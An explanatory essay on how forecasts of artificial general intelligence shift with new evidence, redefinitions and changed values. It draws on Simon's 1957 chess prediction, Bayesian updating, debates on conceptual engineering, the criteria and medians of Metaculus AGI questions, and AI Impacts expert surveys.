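# How forecasts of AI should change when evidence, definitions and values change

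## What can change a forecast: evidence, definitions and values

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will reach some level of ability, or how likely they are to do so by a given date. Researchers have made them since the 1950s. Today they come from surveys of experts, forecasting websites, statistical models and AI companies, and governments and investors use them to plan. The forecasts change often, sometimes because forecasters have learned something about the world, sometimes because they now use the same term for a different event, and sometimes because they judge the outcome by different values. A change from 2045 to 2035 looks the same on a chart in all three cases, but the right response depends on which one caused it.

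An early case is the chess forecast of Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research. On 14 November 1957, Simon told a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". The printed lecture, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contains three more predictions for the same ten years: a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. The blog Conversable Economist reprints the passage at length in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

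Simon and Newell used chess as a sign of broader progress in machine problem solving. Their lecture was about solving problems by rules of thumb and selective search, as people seem to do where no efficient algorithm exists. They believed that a few programs already worked this way, including one that proved mathematical theorems. They expected machines to handle, "in a visible future", the same range of problems as the human mind.

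The champion machine came almost thirty years later than forecast, in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated player, by 3½ games to 2½. Few people took this as a sign that machines were about to match the human mind in general. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's creators, told IEEE Spectrum in *How Computer Chess Changed Programming* that his team had succeeded through engineering, not by digging into the essence of human intelligence. A month after the match, John McCarthy, another founder of the field, reviewed a book on computer chess in *AI as Sport* (1997). He estimated that such play required many millions of times as much computing as a human player does, and took this as a measure of how little anyone understood the principles of AI.

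Simon read the result more generously. In Seirawan, Simon and Munakata's *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), he and Toshinori Munakata argued that most of the machine's improvement over the previous year came from chess knowledge, since doubling its speed had added only a fraction of a move of look-ahead. Yet they also wrote that its basic strategy was not meant to imitate a human, and that computers were still far behind people in complex everyday settings. The predicted event had happened without the general ability that the 1957 lecture had described alongside it. When a philosopher of computing asked Simon for the reference, in Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon replied that he considered the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons. That is hard to reconcile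 with the ten-year limit, but it makes sense if what he cared about was the direction of the field.

### The parts of a forecast

A forecast, in the strict sense, is the probability that an event, under a stated definition, will happen by a certain date, given the forecaster's evidence. It is written P(E by T | I), where E is the event as defined, T is the date and I is the evidence. Changing the event, its definition or the date produces a different forecast, while changing the evidence can change the probability in the same forecast.

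The chess forecast had a firm date and a fairly clear event, but no probability. Simon said only that he was "willing to make" the predictions. His evidence was a short list of programs, and he warned his audience that successful examples were still very few. The lecture contained one resolution criterion (a written condition for deciding whether a forecast event has happened), which was the clause about the rules of competition. Even in chess, this left room for argument. In a mailing list post from October 1997, *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Crocker (1997) argued that the forecast should not yet count as fulfilled, because Deep Blue's makers had tuned it to beat one man and it would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of a real championship. He had a point about the wording, since a champion is someone who wins a title and no title was at stake in the match.

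### New evidence

Bayes' rule gives the rate of exchange between a result and a belief. Suppose a forecaster puts 40% on the claim that a program will beat the champion by a fixed date, and is waiting for a trial match against a strong grandmaster. She thinks the program has an 80% chance of winning the trial if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so a win is twice as likely in the one case as in the other. The program wins. Her new probability is

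(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.32 / 0.56 ≈ 57%.

The calculation is quicker in odds. A probability of 40% is odds of 2 to 3, and the evidence doubles them to 4 to 3, or about 57%. The size of the change depends only on the ratio between how likely she thought a win was if the hypothesis was true and how likely if it was false. If she had thought a win equally likely either way, she would have stayed at 40%, however brilliant the play.

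Sometimes the evidence is so clear that updating a forecast takes little calculation. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott recalled telling his introductory AI class, after Kasparov beat the earlier version of the machine in 1996, that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans. It took them one year.

If the program had lost the trial match, the forecaster would have lowered her estimate to 0.08 / 0.44, or about 18%. Before the match, she gave it a 56% chance of winning (0.32 + 0.24). The average of her two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely she thought each was, came to 0.56 × 57% + 0.44 × 18%, or 40%, the same as her forecast before the match. This is always true, because by the law of total probability a present estimate is the weighted average of the estimates that would follow each possible result. Mathematicians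 call a sequence with this property a martingale. A forecaster who expects, on balance, to be more confident next year should therefore be more confident today.

People often break the rule. In *Predictable Updating About AI Risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described how a company releases a new model, people try it, and many who had not worried about AI become much more worried. That change is reasonable if the model is better than they expected, but if they expected roughly that model, they should have been worried earlier. Someone who puts a danger at 10%, but sees an even chance of putting it at 30% or higher after the next release, should already put it at 15% or higher, even if their estimate would otherwise fall to zero.

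The rule allows forecasts to drift in one direction most of the time, provided that rare, large moves the other way make up for it. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening before some deadline, including a 1% chance of happening this month. In 99 cases out of 100, nothing happens this month and the estimate falls to about 9.1%. In the remaining case, the event happens and the estimate rises to 100%. The average is still 10%, so a long run of small declines does not prove that a forecaster is bad. Real forecasters also have limits. In the discussion under *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a forum post about estimates of AI risk, one participant suggested that a reasoner with limited computing power can correct only for patterns in its own beliefs that it can detect.

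People disagree about whether the rule binds every rational person. The philosopher Kevin Dorst imagines a student who is undecided on whether guns increase safety and is about to enter a liberal college, where students tend to become more liberal. Dorst thinks she can rationally stay at 50% while expecting to end up elsewhere. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a critic's reply, rejects this. For forecasting, it matters why she expects to move. If the college will show her good evidence that points one way, she should lean that way already, but if it will merely surround her with people of one opinion, she has a reason to distrust her later view. Researchers now test language models against the rule too. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have failed it in controlled synthetic settings, and examines how their stated beliefs behave when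 they answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly.

### A new definition

Suppose instead that the trial match never took place, and that over the winter the organisers decided a machine would count as champion only if it won with a strict limit on its computing. The forecaster gives that a 15% chance. Her forecast for "a computer champion" falls from 40% to 15% because the phrase now refers to a different event, though she has learned nothing about computers. She could have known in the autumn that the fall was coming and still have been coherent, because the rule about expected future forecasts applies only to forecasts of the same event. Her expected future probability for the old event is still 40%, and for the new one it was 15% all along.

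Changing a definition changes the event being forecast, and the new event needs its own probability. If the new event can happen only when the old one does, it cannot be more probable than the old one. Beyond this limit, the old probability is not enough to determine the new one without bridge probabilities, which are the chances of the new event given that the old one does or does not occur. Relative dates can also change the event, less visibly, because the wording stays the same. When Simon said "within ten years", the deadline was November 1967, but the same words in a 1960 lecture would have meant 1970.

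Definitions matter more for AI in general than for chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI with broadly human-level ability, but it has no agreed definition, so two people can agree on everything a company's systems can do and still dispute whether it has reached AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed AGI forecasting for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted and the human authors checked. They conclude that much of the apparent dispute over dates comes from different definitions and targets. But they also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

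### Fair redefinition and moved goalposts

People revise definitions for good and bad reasons, and timing often helps to distinguish them. A forecaster who narrows a term before the result is known gives up a possible win along with a possible loss, while one who narrows it afterwards already knows she is avoiding a loss. In *Programming a computer for playing chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that a solution to the problem of computer chess would force people either to admit the possibility of mechanised thinking or to "further restrict" their concept of thinking. Anyone who chose the narrower concept in 1950 could reasonably deny that Deep Blue's victory in 1997 showed thinking, but McDermott noticed how many people were rushing to adopt it that very week. He thought the machine was a little bit intelligent, in a very narrow area.

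A redefinition can be fair even when it comes late, because the old wording may no longer serve the purpose for which people adopted it. Researchers had called chess the "Drosophila" of AI since the 1960s. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, by the historian Ensmenger (2011), explains that they seem to have meant that chess, like the fruit fly in genetics, was simple and familiar, and that studying it could teach them about more complex systems. McCarthy thought that the pursuit of tournament wins had spoiled this, much as if geneticists had spent the century breeding fruit flies for racing. He proposed that tournaments admit only programs with severe limits on computation. Although he proposed this after the match, the change of target looks fair, because the purpose behind it had been on record for three decades and he did not deny that Deep Blue had won or that the win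 was the culmination of 22 years of engineering.

The remaining test is whether anyone still scores the old version of the question. When astronomers found Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, it was unclear whether it counted as a tenth planet in the everyday sense of the word, and in 2006 they adopted a definition that excluded both Eris and Pluto. Suppose someone had bet in 2000 that a tenth planet would be found within the decade. The new definition may well be better astronomy, but the bet must still be judged by how people used the words in 2000, or else declared void. Similarly, the chess forecast turned out false in November 1967, and later insights into intelligence don't change that. If a forecaster keeps the old question open alongside the new one, other people can see how much of a change in her numbers came from the wording.

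### Does a new concept change the subject?

Philosophers have argued over a general form of this problem since the mid-20th century. Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing vague concepts with more exact ones, a process he called explication. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, and it should be precise, fruitful (it should help to state general laws) and simple. His example was replacing "warmer", which describes how things feel, with temperature. P. F. Strawson objected that to answer a philosophical question about an everyday concept with an exact scientific one is "to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

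Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy*, thinks that most readers oversimplify Strawson's objection to explication. The objection rests on the many purposes for which people use everyday concepts, in kitchens, law courts and novels, because puzzles about those concepts grow out of these uses. For example, if one object feels warm to one person and cold to another, they may wonder whether it is really either. A thermometer reading does not settle this, because the concept of temperature was designed for a narrower purpose, in which the puzzle never comes up. Strawson held that solving the puzzle requires showing where the reasoning went wrong and why it had seemed right.

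Pinder, borrowing a distinction from Jonah Schupbach, says that a theorist making a concept precise can prioritise either its usefulness to science or its similarity to the original concept, at some loss to the other. Forecasters face the same choice when they operationalise a loose idea such as AGI by turning it into conditions that can be checked. A benchmark score is easy to verify but may not closely match what the person asking had in mind. Pinder also distinguishes partial explication, in which the theorist introduces the new concept but keeps using the old one, from full explication, in which the new concept replaces the old. Partial explication is safer for a forecast that has not yet been resolved.

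The modern debate concerns "conceptual engineering", the deliberate reform of concepts. Herman Cappelen extended Strawson's objection to every proposal that gives an existing word a new meaning. He replied that the topic can survive such a change as long as people would still ordinarily count as talking about the same thing. Others, including Sally Haslanger and Amie Thomasson, judge whether the topic survives by whether the word keeps its function. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, accepts that Cappelen's reply answers objections based on ordinary judgements of sameness, but argues that it fails against another version of the challenge. Delia Belleri, in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering* (2021), finds both strategies inadequate and prefers to limit how much the objection matters. For McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual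 Engineering and Beyond*, continuity of topic covers several things that people reasonably care about, such as smooth communication and preserving what mattered to those in the conversation. How much each counts depends on the context, and a sensible reform may even change the topic on purpose.

Forecasting needs a stricter standard than any of these. Two people with different definitions of AGI may be discussing the same topic in every sense that Cappelen cares about, and gain from the discussion, but still be assigning probabilities to different events. Sharing a topic is enough for them to argue, but it doesn't justify either of them in averaging their probabilities, or in claiming that the other was wrong when only one of the events has happened.

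### New values

Unlike new evidence or a new definition, a change in the forecaster's own values should not change the probability they give to a purely descriptive event. Whether a computer would beat the champion by November 1967 did not depend on whether anyone would be glad of it, so someone who came to dread the prospect in 1960 should not have changed the odds for that reason.

A change in values can change what a decision-maker does with a forecast. Suppose a precaution costs C and would wholly avert a loss L. It is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds C / L. If she thinks the loss is five times as bad as the cost of the precaution, the threshold is 20%, so she waits when the probability is 10%. If she comes to think the loss is twenty times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%, and she should act at once on the same 10% forecast. Sarma and colleagues give the example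 of a government official and a venture capitalist, who may accept identical forecasts but weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

Values also determine which events seem worth forecasting. A person who wants to win tournaments will ask when a machine will beat the champion. McCarthy wanted to understand thought, so he was interested in how little computing a machine needed to win.

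Changed values can also alter the probability of a plain fact indirectly, because other people's values shape what they build, fund and forbid. By McCarthy's account, chess programmers who wanted tournament success gave up the human-like habit of discarding unpromising moves early around 1969 and let the machine examine every move, because the programs then played better. What they valued helped determine what kind of program became champion. A forecaster who learns of such a shift in other people's values should treat it as evidence and update as usual. For a related reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasts be conditional on choices. An unconditional forecast of 20% gives a decision-maker little idea whether any particular action would change that probability.

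Values and probabilities are not separate when identifying an outcome requires a judgement of good or bad, as it does for "catastrophe" and "benefit". If two forecasters agree on the chance that machines will take over most paid work, but only one of them regards that as a catastrophe, they will give different probabilities of catastrophe without disagreeing about the facts. If one of them later changes her mind about the value of work, her probability of catastrophe changes too. Her new values have changed which outcomes she counts as catastrophes, so the change needs to be handled like any other change of definition.

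In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber (1973) gave the classic account of what they called "wicked" problems. They argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. Policies that respond to social problems therefore cannot be meaningfully correct or false, and talk of optimal solutions makes no sense without severe qualifications. How people describe a wicked problem depends on what they value, so a forecast that it will be "solved" by some date does not refer to a definite event until someone specifies the values that define a solution.

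Simon and Newell had faced the same difficulty in their lecture, which set apart "ill-structured" problems, including those with vague, non-numerical goals, such as judging the quality of an educational system. They hoped that heuristic programs would soon begin to solve these problems. If Rittel and Webber are right, better search methods will not be enough where people disagree about the goal itself. Simon and Newell's forecast about music offers one practical way around this. They left aesthetic value undefined and relied on critics, because one can check whether critics accept a piece. People can still disagree about which critics to ask, and critics in 1967 might well have had different tastes from those of 1957.

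## The Metaculus questions on general AI

Forecasting platforms try to prevent disputes like the one over which critics should judge a computer's music by writing down in advance what will count and who will decide. Metaculus, a website where anyone can publish probabilities and build a record of accuracy, has had two questions on general AI open since 2020. Their criteria are much narrower and odder than the term "AGI" suggests, though newspapers and researchers often quote the answers as AGI forecasts.

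### How Metaculus states and resolves a question

In its FAQ, Metaculus tells question writers to ask about tangible facts, not opinions. It gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, and prefers one about the country's score in a named report for a named year. When a question asks for a date, each forecaster spreads probability over possible dates. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It displays the date by which the combined probability reaches 50%.

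Metaculus lets only its own administrators resolve questions, and tells question authors not to give that power to themselves or to other users. It usually rejects a question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important. Its checklist for authors says that an answer should almost always come from a third party's publication or from the administrators' discretion. Administrators can also declare a result ambiguous, annul a defective question or correct an earlier resolution. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus resolution council* also describes a panel that rules on contested cases.

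### What counts as "weakly general AI"

The older question opened on 18 January 2020. Its first title, as preserved in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, described it as a forecast of AGI. Metaculus later changed the label to "weakly general AI". The question's author wanted a definition close to established benchmarks, and said his definition set a somewhat lower bar than a separate question about human-machine parity. A single system must meet four conditions, each of which he thought a typical college-educated person could meet easily.

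The first condition is that the system reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The test must be of the kind required for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. Nobody ever won that medal, and the contest last ran in 2019, so another test has to be used. Metaculus administrators have said they read the condition as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because Loebner judges asked the chatbots trick questions.

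Whether any system has passed such a test is debatable. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February 2026 post in which Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 as having met the condition. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known experiment with that model in 2025, using conversations of only five minutes. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a persona. That is an impressive result, but a long interrogation by people who know where chatbots fail would be a harder test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called the Turing test the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one with an opponent.

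The second condition is a score of at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret, such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The dataset suggested in the question, Winogrande, still exists. Mollick credited GPT-3 with meeting this condition, but in OpenAI's own 2020 results the model scored below 80% on Winogrande and near 90% only on the older, smaller set. GPT-4 came within three percentage points of 90% in 2023, so current systems very probably reach it. The challenge was designed to resist statistical shortcuts, but according to OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, methods using statistics from large bodies of text did far better on it than its designers had anticipated.

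The third condition requires the system to reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university admissions test, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that meant a score of 600 out of 800, and OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4 in 2023. But the system's training data must also include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers train on much of the public internet and rarely disclose their training data, so the strongest models may well break this rule, and outsiders cannot check. The College Board, which runs the SAT, has since replaced the paper exam with a shorter digital one, though old papers from the specified years still exist.

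The last condition requires the system to learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s Atari game, from the screen and the standard controls, and to explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. Mollick listed this as the only condition not yet met. A general model that could do it may already exist, but no demonstration has settled the matter, and the wording is open to dispute. In September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, an enthusiast had OpenAI's then newest model finish a modern puzzle game. A tool paused the game while the model thought, and supplied the character's position along with screenshots. If someone ran the Atari game in the same way, a judge would have to decide whether thinking time counts towards the 100 hours. The position data would seem to break the rule that the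 system must learn from the screen.

A single "unified" system must also have all four abilities and be able, for example, to explain its answer to an SAT problem or report on its progress in the game. A chatbot that handles images arguably does this already. To resolve the question, someone must demonstrate such a system, or its developers must credibly state that it meets the criteria. OpenAI's claim of an "AGI era", examined in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, is not enough by itself, because a system can meet some definition of AGI without having explored the 24 rooms.

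### What counts as the "first general AI system"

The second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened on 23 August 2020 and has stricter criteria than the first. Its Turing test lasts two hours, participants may exchange text, images and audio, and judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that expose the machine. No standing contest runs such a test, and no system has publicly passed one that Metaculus accepts. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a copy of the question with the same title and criteria.

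The system must also be able to control a robot that assembles a commercial 1:8 scale model kit of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. No public demonstration has satisfied this condition. The requirement makes the question partly about robotics, so software that could do all the world's office work could still fail to qualify.

The knowledge condition requires a system to average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and to score at least 75% in every subject. Leading models passed the required average in 2024. Mistakes in the test complicate the minimum for each subject. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, so a system can lose marks for correct answers.

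The coding condition requires a score of 90% on the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark, counting only the first answer to each. APPS is still available, but developers have moved to harder tests and seldom report it. According to an analysis summarised by Longterm Wiki, from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, those models still lagged on coding as well as robotics. Newer models are much better at programming and may well pass, but this is an inference because no score has been published.

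### How the medians moved

Saved copies of the two question pages give the following community medians.

| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 (on the 31st) | July 2032 (on the 9th) |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
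| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Both questions were still open on 26 October 2026, when Metaculus showed about 1,800 forecasters on the weak question and 1,900 on the general one.

The weak question's median date moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026, while AI systems were improving quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-range questions), the public, AI experts and Todd himself had all underestimated it. It seems strange for a forecast of AI to move later during such a period.

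The passage of time explains part of the change in the median. At the end of August 2025, the community forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Drawing straight lines between those points puts about 36% of the probability before 26 July 2026. If no system has qualified by that date, the remaining 64% becomes the whole forecast, and the new median is the old 68% mark, in about July 2029. The median could therefore have moved more than two years later without any bad news about capabilities. It actually moved less, which is consistent with the community also receiving good news.

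The same arithmetic explains why the forecast for the general question barely moved over that period. Its lower quartile, the date by which the Metaculus community saw a 25% chance of general AI, was 28 November 2027, so the forecast had placed little probability on dates before July 2026.

The odd criteria probably mattered too, though the Atari game cannot account for everything. On 31 August 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had a median forecast of 28 February 2026 for an AI that learns the game in under 30 minutes, whereas the weak question allows 100 hours. Only 61 people had answered it, and they may not have resembled the larger crowd. If their view was typical, forecasters expected the delay to come from the other conditions, or from waiting for one system to meet them all in public.

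Forecasters may also be unsure how the question will be judged. The weak question originally sent disputes to a vote of its author and two AI experts of his choice, whereas Metaculus now tells writers that only administrators may resolve questions. Even if a capable system exists, someone must run the tests and someone must accept the result. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance that a capable system will exist by some date, a 50% chance that anyone will then demonstrate all four abilities, and an 80% chance that the judges will then accept the evidence. Her forecast for the question is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 38%. If she learns that no laboratory cares about the Atari game, she should lower the second number, even though her opinion of AI has not changed.

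The pool of forecasters also changed. The general question had 1,499 participants in the February 2025 copy from Metaculus and 1,741 by 9 August, while its median moved later by more than two years. The weak question gained only about 130 people between August 2025 and July 2026. If the result were a simple median of people's dates, 130 newcomers who all expected a late arrival would move it only to about the 54th percentile of the earlier participants' dates. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, so the real effect could be larger. It is also unclear from the totals how many earlier participants had updated their forecasts.

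The site also lets users propose and vote on "key factors", but these are little help in finding the cause. In October 2025, one of the two most popular factors on the weak question's page was an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna.

The reversal in autumn 2026 is easier to read as a response to evidence. In three months, the weak median moved almost a year earlier and the general median about two years earlier. Both questions were still unresolved, so the passage of time alone would have pushed the medians later. The two questions share no benchmark, so the shifts are more likely to have a common cause than to reflect changed expectations about one test. One possible cause is OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September. Some forecasters may also have begun to expect more lenient judges.

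By 26 October the weak question's lower quartile was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. The question resolves to the date when the qualifying system was first publicly described, even if the judges accept it much later, so forecasters could reasonably think that a qualifying system had already appeared. Others may have left old forecasts in place, and the published quartile does not distinguish between the two.

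### The letter and the spirit

Many people read the Metaculus forecasts without the criteria for resolving the questions. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports the Metaculus median as the community's 50% date for AGI, without mentioning criteria such as the Turing test and the model car. The article later says that nobody agrees on what AGI means. The dashboard "When Will We Get AGI?", which Longterm Wiki has copied, includes the question on weakly general AI among its AGI forecasts.

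Critics of this practice say that the criteria do not support the headline. All the tasks are short, so a system could pass them and still be unable to do a job that takes weeks. A system that could do such a job might also never pass the tests. For example, a commercial chatbot can give itself away in a Turing test by refusing to explain how to make a chemical weapon, and its developer has no commercial reason to train it to impersonate people. In the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders put the chance that the system that resolves the general question will not deserve to be called AGI at 76%. Seven traders are too few to show much, but their estimate illustrates how a forecast of the criteria can differ from a forecast of AGI.

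It is also unclear whether forecasters are answering the question's title or its resolution criteria. Some Metaculus users insist that experienced participants study the criteria, while others suspect that many participants answer the title. If both are right, the community median mixes probabilities for different events, and rewording the title could change the median even if the criteria stayed the same.

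At a meeting on 21 January 2023, eight members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, estimated when a system would be able to pass an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5% of the population for knowledge, with experts on hand to help. To pass, the system had to persuade at least half the judges that it was more human than at least a third of the human participants. The group told members to interpret this definition "in spirit" and ignore annoying edge cases, because judges might still unmask a system long after it had become economically powerful.

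On average, the forecasters gave a 31% chance of general AI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The dates by which they thought it 50% likely averaged 2041, but two late answers, 2050 and 2060, raised that average, and the median of the eight dates was 2038. Their previous public estimate had been 32% within 20 years. The group attributed the increase to further thought, more attention to how progress might unfold year by year, and time spent with the latest systems. It also warned that its track record came mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year.

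Reading the questions in spirit keeps a forecast from failing on a technicality, such as a chatbot being recognizable by how it refuses requests. But nobody outside the group can then say exactly when the event has happened. The members may also have interpreted the spirit differently, and this, rather than disagreement about progress, could explain part of the gap between the earliest 50% date, 2034, and the latest, 2060.

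Some articles have since presented these figures as new. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) dates the group's forecast, a 10% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2041, to January 2026, which is three years too late. TechBullion makes the same mistake and treats the supposed update as evidence of acceleration. A reader who believed either article would think the forecasters had taken into account three years of progress that they had not seen.

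### Four ways to handle a question that has aged

Metaculus could leave the text frozen. All forecasts since 2020 would then be about the same conditions, and the medians in the table would stay comparable. But the question cannot stay relevant if the Loebner Prize is gone and developers have no reason to publish the required scores. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question "misaligned" when its literal wording diverges from its intent, and the weak question has moved in that direction. It can still be used to forecast when the four conditions will be met, provided that people quote it that way. Changing the title from "Artificial General Intelligence" to "weakly general AI" was a good correction because it made the label more accurate without changing the event being forecast.

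Clarification can fix a vague term, as the administrators tried to do for the Loebner test, but it left anyone who had reasonably expected an easier test facing a harder one. Participants in one forum debate proposed a sensible rule, which is to consult the author's intent where the wording is ambiguous but not to override clear wording. Under that rule, Metaculus may decide whether thinking time counts as play in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it may not waive the limit on SAT exams just because it now seems pointless. Metaculus should make each ruling before a candidate system appears, date it, and record the median forecast before and after.

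A larger change to a definition is better handled by a successor question. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who had come to think an earlier definition of AGI was out of date, wrote one that rests entirely on a stricter Turing test. The test lasts at least two hours, and every judge and human participant must have expert knowledge of current AI and its weaknesses. The humans must sincerely try to help the judges identify the AI. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five humans, no more than half the judges may identify the AI as the impostor, whereas guessing would identify it one time in six. The required score is modest, and the difficulty comes from the judges' expertise.

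Barnett's question drops the model car and the benchmarks, so it is not just a harder version of the Metaculus general question. A system could pass his test without being able to use a screwdriver. Anyone who moves from one question to the other therefore needs bridge probabilities. If the old question stays open, its forecasters still get their scores, but each question may attract fewer forecasters.

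The last resort is to annul the question or send it to a panel. Annulment avoids a false verdict, but *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that it usually leaves forecasters without a reward, which reduces their incentive to take part. A panel can still resolve the question. In 2016 two forecasters bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, they could not agree on what "regularly", "sell" or even "restaurant" meant, so an arbiter settled the bet. But when a panel has wide discretion, forecasters end up predicting its decision rather than progress in AI. One would-be trader refused to bet on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which depended on agreement among industry experts, because he thought such experts were biased.

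Metaculus should probably keep the wording of the two questions, publish rulings on the ambiguous parts now, and run successor questions alongside them. A panel should have authority over the facts and the remaining ambiguities, such as whether a substitute contest is close enough to the Loebner Prize, but not over whether an impressive system deserves to be called AGI. Annulling a question is justified only if one of its conditions becomes impossible to judge. This could happen with the limit on SAT exams in training data if developers never disclose what they trained on.

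## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Another way to forecast general AI is to ask experts, in plain words, when machines will outperform people, without specifying tests such as assembling a car kit or playing an Atari game. The longest-running survey of this kind comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. No administrator will rule on the answers, so respondents must decide for themselves what the words mean, and seemingly minor differences in wording have moved their answers by decades.

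### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. About 15%, 2,778 people, took part in its survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes several precautions. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to reply. Respondents were paid, and before the survey began, test respondents talked through the questions aloud to show how they understood them.

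Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. For a question about timing, everyone supplied three points on a curve, in one of two formats. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities, and said how many years would pass before the chance of the milestone reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received fixed years, and gave the chance of the milestone within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, which starts at zero and rises towards 100%. They averaged the curves of all n respondents,

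F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n,

and the headline date is the year t in which F(t) reaches 50%.

That date can differ from the middle respondent's answer. Suppose three researchers have 50% dates of 2035, 2045 and 2150. The middle date is 2045, but if the three give probabilities of 80%, 50% and 5% for arrival by 2045, the average is 45%, so it doesn't reach 50% until after 2045. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the survey and pointed out that fitting the curves and combining them both depend on judgement.

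The average also does not show how enormously individual curves for the same milestone differed. Yet when AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when the milestone would be reached, only 10% answered "a lot". Quadrupling the sample between 2022 and 2023 made the average more precise but did not reduce the disagreement among respondents.

### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

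Two of the milestones cover all human work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both milestones, respondents were to ignore anything for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

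In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the question about occupations. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It gave a 10% chance of full automation of labour by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

This is very odd, because an occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. On that reading, full automation must be at least as probable as HLMI by any given date, so its 50% date should be no later than HLMI's, but the forecast put it 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years.

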